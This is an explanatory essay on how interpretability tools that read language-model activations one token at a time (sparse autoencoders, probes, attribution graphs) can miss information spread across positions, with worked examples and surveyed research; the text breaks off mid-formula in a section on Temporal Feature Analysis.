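# What interpretability methods miss when they read activations one token at a time

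## Reading a language model one token at a time

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain what a neural network does from the numbers it computes along the way. In a language model, software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token has a position in the text. The text then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for each position. The activations therefore form a grid of layers and positions. Each activation has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

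Most interpretability tools take activations one position at a time, score them by size, and then average, sum or rank the scores. This approach takes little compute and works on texts of any length, and much of what the field knows comes from it. It also loses information, which matters most when a tool finds nothing. An auditor who searches a model for a dangerous behaviour and doesn't find it needs to know whether the tool could have detected it.

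### What one position holds

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and much of the vocabulary for analyzing them comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). A transformer starts with a stored list of numbers for each token. Each layer takes the current activation at a position, computes something from it, and adds the result back. The running total is called the residual stream. A typical layer contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately, and attention, the only part that moves information between positions. Without attention, a model can predict the next token only from the current one. It can learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack", but little beyond such pairs.

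Attention uses several heads that run in parallel. For position i, a head computes a weight Aᵢⱼ for every position j up to and including i by comparing the activations at the two positions, xᵢ and xⱼ, through the product xᵢᵀ B xⱼ. The weights are positive and add up to one, and together they form the attention pattern. The head then adds the sum over j of Aᵢⱼ C xⱼ to the residual stream at position i. B and C are different matrices, both fixed by training. Elhage and colleagues call the part that sets the weights the QK circuit (for query and key) and the part that determines what the head copies the OV circuit (for output and value). Because the two are separable, a tool can describe what a head copies from a position without explaining why the head gave that position its weight.

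Because of attention, the activation at the fortieth position carries information about much more than the fortieth token. Elhage and colleagues prefer "residual stream" to the older term "embedding" partly because they believe part of the stream is often set aside for information about other tokens. Later measurements support this belief. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) found that up to 80% of the variation in an activation lies in the space spanned by the preceding 500 activations. In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) trained a small transformer on artificial sentences in which one hidden variable generates each pair of tokens, another generates each pair of pairs, and so on up a tree. After the first layer, the activation at the second token of each pair encoded the variable that generated the pair. After the second layer, the activation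 at every fourth position encoded the variable that generated the group of four.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for essentially all parameter settings, different prompts give different activations at the last token, so in principle no information about the prompt is lost. Billions of comparisons on six models found no collisions. However, the paper's algorithm for recovering the prompt uses the activations at every position of a layer, and the paper leaves efficient recovery from the last one alone to future work. Two activations can differ in ways that identify the text exactly but that no simple readout can detect.

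### Sparse autoencoders, probes and attribution

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. In slightly simplified notation from *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), an encoder turns the activation x into a list of feature values f = σ(Wx + b), most of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds the activation as x̂ = Df + c, where the columns of D are the dictionary. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀. The first term measures reconstruction error, the second counts the features in use, and λ sets the weight of the second term. Other versions penalise the sum of the feature values instead, or keep only the K largest. The dictionaries can be very large. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features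 on 8 billion activations from a layer of only 512 neurons. To label a feature, researchers usually look up the texts on which its value is largest. To judge the SAE as a whole, they often report variance explained, which is one minus the average squared reconstruction error divided by the average squared distance of activations from their mean.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to detect a single property chosen beforehand, such as whether a statement is false. A linear probe, by far the most common kind, computes w · x + b, which measures how far the activation x extends in one direction w, and a threshold turns the result into a yes or a no. Training a probe requires labelled examples, which an SAE doesn't need, but McDougall and colleagues note that probing takes far fewer resources than a comprehensive suite of SAEs.

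Attribution methods estimate how much one part of a computation contributed to another part, or to the output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds attribution graphs in which each node is a feature active at a particular position, a token of the prompt, a candidate output, or an error term for what the features fail to reconstruct. The features come from a relative of the SAE that imitates the MLPs. The edge from a source to a target has weight a × w, where a is the source's activation and w is the total strength of the linear paths between the two. The paths are linear only because the method holds the attention patterns fixed at their values on that prompt. Circuit discovery looks for the smallest set of components and connections that carries out a given task. A common version estimates the importance of a connection as (z* − z) · ∇m, where z is the value the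 connection carries, z* is the value it carries on a contrasting prompt, and ∇m is the rate at which a chosen measure of the output changes as z changes.

### Rate codes and temporal codes

Neuroscientists have argued for decades over a similar question. Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes, and an experimenter can count the spikes in a time window or record when each one occurred. In a rate code, the count carries the information, while in a temporal code, the timing of spikes within the window carries information that the count lacks.

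In *Multiplexing Stimulus Information through Rate and Temporal Codes in Primate Somatosensory Cortex*, Harvey, Saal and colleagues (2013) recorded 211 neurons in the touch area of the cortex of awake macaques while a probe vibrated against the skin of the hand at 50 to 800 cycles per second. Firing rates rose steadily with the vibration's amplitude but carried almost no information about its frequency, which affected the rates of only 3% of the neurons. But some neurons fired at a consistent point in the vibration's cycle, in a few cases at frequencies up to 800 cycles per second, which requires sub-millisecond precision. A vibration at 200 cycles per second was barely distinguishable from one at 300 or 400 by firing rates alone, but easy to distinguish by spike timing. People also tell these vibrations apart easily. When human volunteers judged how different pairs of complex vibrations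 felt, the monkeys' firing rates accounted for 41% of the variance in the judgements, and the intervals between spikes, which reflect both rate and timing, accounted for 67%. An experimenter who had kept only the rates would have measured amplitude well but had no way to see from the data that frequency was missing.

Recordings of this kind show only that timing and perception are correlated. In *Temporal patterns in electrical nerve stimulation*, Ng, Olausson and colleagues (2020) manipulated the timing by sending bursts of electrical pulses into the finger nerves of twelve volunteers. The frequency that people felt depended on the silent gap between bursts and was two to four times lower than expected from the average pulse rate.

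*Contribution of spike timing to the neural code* (Panzeri, Engel and Celotto, 2026) reviews thirty years of work on spike timing and reports that in many studies averaging over time discards considerable information about the stimulus. Counting spikes is not wrong in general, though. In a touch study the review cites, coarse firing rates tracked the animals' choices better than millisecond timing did. The review separates the information that neural activity encodes from the information that the rest of the brain reads out and uses. The same caution applies to a language model, since recovering a property from an activation with a probe does not show that later layers use it.

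The comparison with the cortex is limited because a transformer has no spikes or spike times. It computes each activation once per layer, as a list of graded values, and the nearest counterparts to timing are a token's position, the order of the tokens, and the attention pattern that links positions. Interpretability researchers may have one advantage, since attention may already have written a summary of the order of earlier tokens into a single later activation, whereas a spike count keeps no trace of the order of the spikes. Results from the cortex therefore make it plausible that averaging loses something in language models, but they give no estimate of how much.

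### What an average-activation code assumes

The counterpart of a rate code can be called an average-activation code. This is the assumption that meaning lies in how strongly something fires, per token or on average, and not in order or position. *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a related criticism, that circuit analysis, probing and causal interventions mostly study static snapshots or local causal links. The term "average-activation code" covers three assumptions, and a tool can rely on one without the others: that each position can safely be read alone, that only the magnitude of a score matters, and that averaging or summing scores over positions does no harm.

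| Tool | Reads each position alone | Counts only magnitude | Averages or sums over positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE | Yes | Yes, for each feature | Not at inference; yes in training and evaluation |
| Linear probe | Usually | Yes, along one direction | Only to get one score for a whole text |
| Attribution graph | No, edges join positions | Largely, since pruning keeps the strongest influences | No, each position has its own nodes |
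| Automatic circuit discovery, usual form | Partly: it scores connections position by position, against an output that depends on all of them | Yes, it ranks connections by score | Yes, one total per connection |

A standard SAE does not average across tokens at inference, although critics sometimes describe SAEs as averaging. Given a thousand activations, it returns a thousand lists of feature values in their original order, which an analyst is free to study. Averaging happens during training and when researchers analyze the results. The training objective adds up errors token by token, and Lubana and colleagues prove that this amounts to assuming that tokens are independent. Variance explained is also an average over tokens, as are many of the summaries that researchers use to pick out interesting features. If a standard SAE misses a pattern that spans several positions, the encoder is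 a more likely cause than averaging, because it receives only one activation at a time.

A probe that reads only the last token of a prompt involves no averaging across tokens. A monitor that classifies a long conversation needs a pooling rule, such as the mean or the maximum, to combine many per-token scores into one, and the choice of rule can matter as much as the probe.

### Omission, fragmentation and masking

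Information can go missing in more than one way, and the remedy depends on which.

Omission means that the method never takes the information in. For example, Ameisen and colleagues state that their attribution graphs, which use fixed attention patterns, account for what moves between positions but not for why it moved. Further work on the finished graph can't supply the reason, because the calculation left it out.

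Fragmentation occurs when the method captures the information but splits it across many features. Suppose the activations for the days of the week lie along a smooth curved surface. Lubana and colleagues argue that if the surface has more dimensions than the number of features the SAE may activate, the SAE tends to cut it into patches and give each patch its own set of features, so no single feature represents the whole surface.

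Masking happens when a larger quantity hides the information in a score. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) describe in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* how a connection that matters a lot at one position can rank below connections that matter slightly at many. The most extreme case involves massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few positions. They occur with attention sinks, which are positions that draw heavy attention whatever their content. Delisle and Tan (2026) show in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that these values can dominate variance explained so much that an SAE scores almost perfectly while reconstructing everything else poorly.

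A toy example shows how the three differ. Suppose a probe gives each token a raw score for refusal, and two six-token replies produce these scores:

- Reply A: 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1
- Reply B: 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9

In reply A the model starts to refuse and then complies, while in reply B it starts to comply and then refuses. A safety team would care about the difference, but both replies have a mean of 0.5 and a maximum of 0.9, and any pooling rule that ignores position must give them the same score. This omission occurs at the pooling step. The per-token scores still contain the order, since subtracting the mean of the first half from the mean of the second gives −0.8 for reply A and +0.8 for reply B.

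Fragmentation appears if we replace the probe with an SAE that has split refusal into three features, each with a value of 0.9 on a different refusing token and zero elsewhere. Each feature averages 0.15 over the reply. In a ranking by average value, an unrelated feature that fires at 0.2 on every token ranks above all three, although a single intact refusal feature would have averaged 0.45 and ranked above it.

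The same probe can illustrate masking if the first token of every reply scores 50, whatever that token is. Before this change, reply A averaged 0.5, five times the average of a reply with no refusal in it, which scored 0.1 on every token. After it, the averages are about 8.7 and 8.4, a difference of 3%.

The example may understate what single-position tools can detect, because it considers only the six scores. The activation at the sixth token may also carry information about earlier tokens. If attention has copied enough of that information forward, a different probe, trained to detect a change of course, could distinguish reply A from reply B at that position alone. Researchers have to measure whether a model keeps this information, and at which position.

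## Information that models keep at particular positions

Trained models gather some information at the last token of a name and some at the end of a sentence, and they compute some only after a question requires it. The position a tool reads therefore matters, though it hardly would if attention copied everything in the earlier text into every later activation, which is possible in principle.

### Names and long words

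Tokenizers often split words at points unrelated to their meaning. The tokenizer of Llama-2-7b, an open model from Meta, splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". A model therefore has to assemble words and names from pieces, and studies of factual recall from 2022 and 2023 found that it does so at the last piece. Facts about the Space Needle, for example, collect at the token "le". The model can't identify the name at "Space", because the text might continue with "Jam" or "Station".

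In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on every layer of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b to identify, from a single activation, the token at that position or at a position up to three places back. At the last token of a multi-token name, accuracy dropped sharply within the early layers, both for that token and for the ones before it. Accuracy did not drop this way at other tokens, including the earlier tokens of the same name. The activation at "Wars" in "Star Wars" seems to come to represent the film instead of the two words.

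"Erasure" is a strong word for this. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different prompts almost always give different activations, so information about the pieces is still there, even though a linear probe can no longer read it. The drop is also an unreliable sign that a model treats a string as one unit. When Feucht and colleagues used it to find such units in Wikipedia articles, 44.9% of the sequences they recovered from Llama-2-7b were multi-token words or names, compared with only 5% from Llama-3-8b. Some of the other sequences were set phrases such as "gold medalists".

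Models retain more information about spelling than the word "erasure" suggests. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) put words into a sentence that contained no question about them and probed the words' own tokens in 16 open models. In every model, the probes identified a word's first, last and most frequent letters better than a baseline that used only its length and its unordered set of letters. About 70% of this advantage was already present before the first layer, in the stored list of numbers for each token. The method selects the layer where a probe works best, so later layers could still lose some of this information.

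An analyst who reads only the activation at "Star" will usually find little about the film. The film is represented at "Wars", but past the early layers it is hard to recover the words of its name from that position. Averaging over a word's own tokens can help, and in the spelling study it was the better way to recover the first letter, though not the last. Averaging over a 200-token paragraph, however, gives the one position that represents the film a weight of 1/200.

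### Full stops

The full stop is the first position where a whole sentence is available, and work from 2023 found signals of a sentence's truth and sentiment at punctuation marks. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the earlier text each position holds. They combined a token's activations from all layers into one vector eᵢ, trained a copy of the model to rebuild the preceding text from it, and scored the token by −log P(w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁ | eᵢ). A low score means the text was easy to rebuild. Punctuation marks and determiners such as "the" scored lowest in every model family they examined, while nouns had some of the highest scores.

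They also deleted such tokens from test questions. The accuracy of Llama-3-8B on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 43.0% to 41.9% without punctuation and to 36.5% without common function words. This is weaker evidence, because deleting these words also damages the question's grammar.

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, ran a stricter test on seven models. They trained a decoder, a small transformer, to reproduce a sentence or list word for word from the activation at its final full stop. For sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", it was right every time, at all five layers tested in each model. It usually got more than 85% of lists of three to five nouns exactly right, and more than half of the sentences with more varied syntax. The vocabulary was small, with 80 occupations and 16 verbs in the simple sentences,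 so ordinary text would be harder. But the decoder needed information about word order to succeed, because "The captain helped the baker" and "The baker helped the captain" contain the same words.

One list of numbers can hold the order as well as the words, though not if it is a plain sum. If the activation for "cats chase dogs" were just the sum of a vector for each word, "dogs chase cats" would have the same activation. McCoy and colleagues propose that models instead approximate a tensor product representation, in which each word vector f is multiplied by a vector r for its role:

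h = f_cats r_subjectᵀ + f_chase r_verbᵀ + f_dogs r_objectᵀ

Each product is a matrix, so exchanging cats and dogs changes the total. Multiplying h by a vector u recovers the subject, f_cats, if u's product with r_subject is one and its product with the other two roles is zero. In a real model, a linear transformation then turns the matrix into an activation. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, fitted this formula to activations at the full stops of simple sentences in three language models and explained more than 60% of the variation in each. Much of the variation remains unexplained, but ordinary linear probes on the same activations also identified the subject, verb and object with high accuracy.

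It is less clear how much models rely on these summaries. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models on small reasoning problems, such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?", and then set chosen activations to zero, one layer at a time. In five of the twelve layers of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, accuracy stayed high when they zeroed everything except the full stops and question marks, and collapsed when they zeroed only those, so the punctuation was both sufficient and necessary. The same was true in one of the 24 layers of a DeepSeek model, and in none of the layers of a Gemma model from Google. Even the GPT-2 result depends mostly on the question mark, which was sufficient alone in the last five layers. Since the question mark ends the prompt, where the model has to produce its answer,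 this is only weak evidence about full stops in the middle of a text. Full stops were necessary in the first five layers but not sufficient there.

McCoy and colleagues also used a Gemma model, though a newer and larger one, when they recovered sentences from the full stop. A model may therefore keep a readable summary that it does not need for a given task. A tool that reads only the full stop can recover nearly all of a short sentence, while one that reads only a noun in the middle will miss much of the context. Averaging the activations over the six tokens of "The spy helped the poet." gives the full stop a weight of one-sixth.

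### Which attribute belongs to which entity

When a text mentions several people and several things, a model has to keep track of which belongs with which. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that it does this by attaching matching tags, called binding ID vectors. In a text about a green square and a blue circle, "green" and "square" receive one tag, and "blue" and "circle" receive another. They altered activations and found evidence for this mechanism in every sufficiently large model in the Pythia and LLaMA families. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) then identified a subspace of the activations that mainly encodes the order in which entities and attributes appear, and reported that this subspace affects binding. The prevailing view became that models retrieve by position. On this view, a model asked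 what Tim loves locates Tim in the fourth clause and retrieves the object from there.

*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) showed that this account works only for short lists. The researchers used two prompts. In the first, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the second, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. They copied the activation at the last token of the second prompt into the first, just before the model retrieves its answer. If the activation encodes a position, the model should answer "jam", from the second clause of the first prompt. If it encodes the name Ann, the model should answer "ale", and if it encodes a direct pointer to the word "pie", the model should answer "pie".

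The model used all three mechanisms. In lists of 20 clauses, position determined the answer at the beginning and end of the list but accounted for only about 20% of the behaviour in the middle, where many other answers came from clauses near the right one. A formula combining the three mechanisms had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's output probabilities, where 1 means identical. A formula using position alone scored 0.44, worse than the 0.50 for treating all clauses as equally likely. The pattern held in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

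One position can also carry information about two entities. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave Qwen3-32B lists of eight characters, with four sentences that hinted at a trait of each, and probed the activations at the full stops. The probes recovered the current character's trait almost perfectly and the previous character's with high accuracy. The two probes read different directions, and their weights had a correlation of only 0.11. The model used the information about the previous character to answer questions such as who came after Alice. To answer whether anyone in the story was tall, it used the tall character's own tokens, although the next character's tokens also contained the answer.

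A probe that has learned to recognise "brave" on a brave character's own tokens may miss the same trait on the next character's tokens, even though the information is there. Averaging activations across tokens loses more information. In a simplified version of Feng and Steinhardt's proposal, each activation is a word vector plus a tag. For a green square and a blue circle, the four activations are green + t₁, square + t₁, blue + t₂ and circle + t₂. For a blue square and a green circle, they are blue + t₁, square + t₁, green + t₂ and circle + t₂. Both sets add up to green + blue + square + circle + 2t₁ + 2t₂, so their averages are identical and don't show which shape has which colour.

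### Fetching an answer when the question comes

Facts in a text can also change, and a model could update its record immediately or only when asked about them. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, tested this with prompts in which Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The prompt then gives an instruction to swap the contents of R and S and asks what R contains. They copied activations between prompts that differed in a single respect, such as the object in Box S, to see which positions influenced the answer.

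In Gemma-2-9B, information about the sock went directly from its first mention to the end of the prompt, while information about the boxes went through the swap instruction and the question. The model seems to store the original pairs and a record of the swap, then combine them at the end, when it redirects the question about R to the place where the text described S. Of the model's 672 attention heads, 38 were enough to answer 89% of the questions correctly, compared with 34% for random sets of 38.

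One group of these heads selects which place in the list to read from. When Oh and Demberg replaced only this group's attention patterns with those from a prompt that called for the first object in the list, the score for "rabbit", the first object in the original prompt, rose by 6.79. When the patterns came from a prompt that had different objects but called for the same place in the list as the original, the score for that prompt's object rose by only 0.26. The attention patterns therefore carry the object's place in the list, while information about the object itself stays at its original position.

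An analyst who examined every token up to the end of the swap instruction would therefore find the old pairs and the instruction, but might not be able to read from any activation that R now holds the sock. Better pooling would not help, because the model has not yet combined the pairs with the instruction. Acharya and colleagues found a similar case in their spelling study. In a sentence with no question, probes on a word's own tokens predicted its length no better than the baseline. When the prompt requested the length and included three worked examples, probe accuracy at the answer position was 38 percentage points above the baseline. For properties that depended on the question in this way, the signal was stronger in larger models, and the increase came from the second half of the layers.

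### Counting characters to break a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of such a mechanism, the one Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens without their character counts or the line width. Yet when the researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, it predicted line breaks correctly by the third line. In their main example, the width is 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word is "aluminum". The word needs ten characters with its space and full stop, so the model should start a new line.

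The model first estimates how many characters the current line contains. Several first-layer attention heads attend to the previous line break for a certain number of tokens and then spread their attention over the tokens since. The attention remaining on the line break indicates roughly how many tokens have passed. The heads convert this into characters at about four per token and correct for unusually long or short tokens. Five heads together predict the character count with an R² of 0.93, where 1 would be perfect.

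The model represents the count along a curve. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among the 150 averages. The averages trace a twisting path through those dimensions that looks like a helix in the first three. A curve in a few dimensions keeps neighbouring counts close and distant ones apart. A straight line would have to be very long to keep 150 values distinguishable, and giving each value its own dimension would use too many dimensions. To check that the model uses this curve, the researchers replaced the part of the activation in these six dimensions with the average for a different count, and the model's prediction of a line break changed accordingly.

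Next, the model compares the character count for the current line with the line width, which it stores at the line-break tokens. Attention heads that the paper calls boundary heads make this comparison. Their QK circuits rotate the curve that represents one quantity against the curve for the other, so that a count of i lines up with a width slightly larger than i. Each head therefore attends strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. This would not work if each quantity were stored as a single number, because the product of two numbers grows with both and has no peak where they match. One boundary head responds almost identically to 5 and to 17 remaining characters, so the model adds up the outputs of several heads with different offsets.

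Finally, the model combines the number of characters remaining with the length of the likely next word. It represents the two numbers in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary separates the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. The researchers derived such a boundary from average activations and tested it on real text, where it ranked a random position that needed a line break above a random one that didn't 91% of the time.

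A tool that reads only the last token before "aluminum" can recover the count and an estimate of the remaining space, but it has to read a line break to recover the line width. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to use probes without SAE-like features and made little progress, partly because they did not expect to find the width only at the line breaks. Averaging activations over a whole line would be of little use. The mean of points spread along a winding curve generally lies off the curve, and any two full lines of the same width have nearly the same mean, so the mean can't be used to tell how far along the line a given token is.

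The sparse features did better than an average. Ten of them cover the counts in overlapping ranges, such as 35 to 55 and 45 to 65, and two or three active features are enough to place an activation quite accurately on the curve, so fragmentation loses little information in this case. But ten separate ranges do not show that the features form a curve, or that a head can compare two quantities by rotating it. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra difficulty of such a description a "complexity tax".

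T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) found similar curves in open models. The count was easiest to read in layers 3 to 18, depending on the model, rather than in the first two. In Llama-3.1-8B, three dimensions captured 97% of the variation among the average activations. GPT-2 models got only 12% to 20% of line breaks right, compared with 71% to 78% for Gemma-2. The features' automatic labels often sounded plausible but didn't mention that the features track position in the line.

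### Position features before the first layer

Problems remain even when labels are accurate, as a simpler case in GPT-2 small shows. The activation that enters this model's first layer is the sum of two stored vectors, one for the token and one for its position in the text. An analyst can therefore compute every possible input and check exactly what an SAE does with it. One SAE for these activations has 24,576 features, of which only about 50 respond mainly to position. Each of these fires over a limited range of positions, so a label that states the range is accurate and easy to write.

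There are fewer such features than positions because the vectors for neighbouring positions are very similar, and the training penalty discourages the SAE from using a separate feature for each. The vectors form a smooth spiral. A list of 50 correct labels gives the order of the features along the spiral but leaves out their directions, which show how it bends and how far apart its turns are.

The SAE also fails on texts longer than the 128 tokens it saw in training. At later positions, features for much earlier positions activate, as do features for tokens that are not in the text. For example, a feature for arrows such as "->" fires on the fragment "leep". This problem does not seem to affect models that encode position by rotating vectors inside attention, as most current models do.

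A position feature has a small mean over a whole text because it is inactive at most positions, so ranking features by that mean would put it near the bottom. Averaging the feature over all possible tokens at one fixed position instead removes the tokens' influence and leaves that of position, which makes the 50 features easy to find. Gurnee and colleagues found their ten counting features in much the same way, by averaging each feature separately for every character count.

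## Why standard sparse autoencoders treat tokens as independent

The sparse features in the line-breaking and GPT-2 examples came from networks that received one activation at a time, and training did not reward them for treating neighbouring tokens consistently. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana and colleagues argue that training this way amounts to assuming that the concepts active at one token have no bearing on those active at the next. They reach this conclusion by interpreting the SAE's training loss in terms of probability.

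### From a training loss to a prior

For a text of T tokens, and leaving out the constant c, an SAE minimises

Σₜ ( ‖xₜ − Dfₜ‖² + λR(fₜ) )

where fₜ is the list of feature values at token t and R is the sparsity penalty, such as the number of active features.

Now imagine a random process that generates an activation in two steps. It draws a list of feature values f with probability P(f), and then adds random noise to Df to produce x. Someone who knows x and wants the most probable f can use Bayes' rule, by which P(f | x) is proportional to P(x | f) P(f). Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum:

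−log P(f | x) = −log P(x | f) − log P(f) + constant

If the noise is Gaussian, −log P(x | f) is the squared error ‖x − Df‖², apart from constants. If P(f) is proportional to exp(−λR(f)), −log P(f) is the sparsity penalty, again apart from a constant. The f that minimises the SAE loss is therefore the most probable explanation of the activation under this process. Statisticians call P(f) the prior because it describes which lists of features are likely before anyone sees the activation. A real SAE only approximates the best f, because its encoder computes f in one pass instead of searching for it.

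Over a whole text the penalties add up, and the exponential of a sum is a product:

P(f₁, …, f_T) ∝ exp(−λR(f₁)) × … × exp(−λR(f_T))

A joint probability that splits this way describes independent draws, all from the same distribution because every factor has the same form. If R counts the active features, each additional one multiplies the prior probability by e^−λ, whether or not the same feature was active at the previous token. Lubana and colleagues illustrate the problem with a sentence that mentions a boy's Gryffindor scarf, round glasses and wand before it names Harry Potter. Under the prior, a Harry Potter feature being active at "scarf" doesn't make it more likely to be active at "glasses". Token order doesn't matter either, so shuffling all the training activations across documents would leave the total loss for a given SAE unchanged.

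The independence assumption also applies to the number of active features. A TopK SAE, which keeps only the K largest features, uses exactly K at every token. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs penalise the sum of the feature values or the number of active features, and a BatchTopK SAE fixes only the average number over a batch of tokens, so all three can use more features at some tokens than at others. But their priors give this number the same distribution at every position in the text. For BatchTopK the independence is only approximate, because the batch total is fixed and using more features at one token leaves fewer for the others.

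A trained SAE's features can still be correlated across tokens, because neighbouring activations are often similar and the encoder maps similar activations to similar features. The independence prior makes a difference when a feature reduces reconstruction error by barely more than its sparsity penalty, because the SAE can't use the surrounding text to determine whether the feature should be active.

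### What it costs to keep a feature active

Many of the properties that an analyst would want a feature for, such as the language of a passage or who is speaking in a dialogue, apply to a stretch of text and rarely change from one token to the next. The activations for a whole passage therefore contain a lot of repetition that an SAE could exploit. A standard SAE instead encodes the feature again at every token, and its sparsity objective counts each activation separately.

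Suppose a feature for French would have values of 1.2, 0.9, 1.1 and 0.8 at four successive tokens of a French passage. If the feature's direction has length one and is perpendicular to the others in use, activating it reduces the squared error by the square of its value, which is 1.44, 0.81, 1.21 and 0.64. With λ = 1 and a penalty on the number of active features at each token, the loss is lowest when the feature fires only at the first and third tokens, although all four are equally French. Its average over the passage is then 0.575 instead of 1. If the SAE's loss included the penalty only once for the whole passage, activating the feature at all four tokens would reduce the error by 4.1 and add a penalty of 1, so the feature would stay on throughout.

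This effect, "spurious localization", would explain a common pattern in SAE features. A feature may fire most on texts that share an obvious property, yet switch on and off within each text for no visible reason. A label such as "legal contracts" describes the texts but not the switching, so an analyst may mistake a feature that fires at scattered tokens in contracts for one that detects contracts. Spurious localization is a plausible explanation, but feature absorption can also stop a feature from firing on particular words, when a more specific feature for the word takes over part of its direction.

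An encoder that could use earlier tokens might not have to activate the French feature again at every token. It would activate the feature once, where the language becomes clear, and the decoder would carry it forward until something changed. The features would then describe what is new at each token. But the step that uses earlier tokens could become so powerful that it is as hard to interpret as the attention it imitates.

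### When nearby activations need different features

Lubana and colleagues also prove a geometric result about SAEs whose sparsity budget is too small. Suppose the activations lie on a smooth surface and vary in m independent directions around some point. If the SAE can use only K features at a time, with K smaller than m, and still reconstructs the activations accurately, then some activations close to that point must have different sets of active features.

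The proof is by contradiction. If all the activations near the point used the same K features, their reconstructions would lie in a flat K-dimensional region, because the decoder only adds up multiples of fixed directions. The activations vary in m dimensions, which is more than K, so the reconstructions would miss at least one direction of variation and the error would be high. With a budget of two features and three directions of variation, one pair of features can cover only a plane, and the SAE has to switch to another pair to reach points outside it. Lubana and colleagues call this support switching, where the support is the set of active features.

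An analyst who compares two such activations by their features may find little in common between them, even though the model processes them in nearly the same way. How often this happens depends on m, which is hard to measure. Even when K is larger than m, the theorem does not rule out switching. However, switching does not always hide much, as the ten overlapping features for character counts showed.

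### Measurements along a text

If later activations contain more concepts than earlier ones, a fixed sparsity budget will eventually be too small. To test this, Lubana and colleagues took the activations at one position in many different texts, scaled each to length one, and estimated their dimensionality as

d = 1 / (average squared cosine similarity between activations from different texts)

For activations spread evenly over k perpendicular directions, d equals k. In two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, d rose steadily with position. When the researchers shuffled the positions within each text, d stayed nearly constant. They conclude that activations become denser as the text goes on and that the number of concepts needed to explain them varies.

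The measurement supports a weaker conclusion than that. It compares activations from different texts, so it measures how varied they are as a group, while a sparsity budget limits the number of features in each activation. If each text had a single topic feature, drawn at random from a hundred perpendicular ones, two texts would share a topic one time in a hundred. Then d would be about 100, even though one feature per activation would be enough. The rise in d could just mean that texts have less in common with one another as they go on.

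Reconstruction error gives more direct evidence. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) tracked the error at each token position for SAEs with 131,000 features in the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B. For the residual stream, the error rose rapidly from near zero over the first few tokens, then more slowly until it levelled off. An earlier version of the work by Lubana and colleagues also reports that reconstruction gets worse over time. But in *Gemma Scope*, the error for MLP outputs peaked at about the tenth token and then declined slightly, and the error for attention outputs was nearly flat after 100 tokens. *Gemma Scope* also measured how much the SAEs' errors harmed the model's predictions at each position, but the results were too noisy to show a clear trend.

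The figure of up to 80% comes from a separate test of independence, which measured how much of the variation in activations the preceding activations explain. For each text, Lubana and colleagues took the activation at position t and found the combination of preceding activations closest to it. They then divided the variance of these combinations across texts by the variance of the activations. With 500 preceding activations, the ratio reached 80%. Activations in Gemma-2-2B have 2,304 entries, so 500 random directions would capture only about 22% of their variance on average.

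The calculation uses the activation at position t to choose the best combination, so 80% is not the share one could have predicted from the earlier text. It also doesn't show how much of the overlap is specific to that text. The paper's baselines are random directions and the first token, but 500 activations from an unrelated document might also explain much of the variance, because all of a model's activations share some structure. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) ran a control of this kind for individual features in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, and found that the signal along a feature's direction fades more slowly in real documents than in sequences of unrelated sentences. Activations clearly depend on their context, but 80% is closer to an upper limit on what standard SAEs overlook than to an estimate of it.

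### Temporal Feature Analysis

Lubana and colleagues propose an alternative called Temporal Feature Analysis, which splits each activation into a predictable part that comes from the context and a new part that the current token contributes:

xₜ ≈ D(pₜ + nₜ)

Both parts use the same dictionary D. An attention layer, which is trained along with the dictionary, computes the predictable code pₜ. In simplified form,

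pₜ = Σ αₜₛ vₛ, summed over the earlier positions s < t

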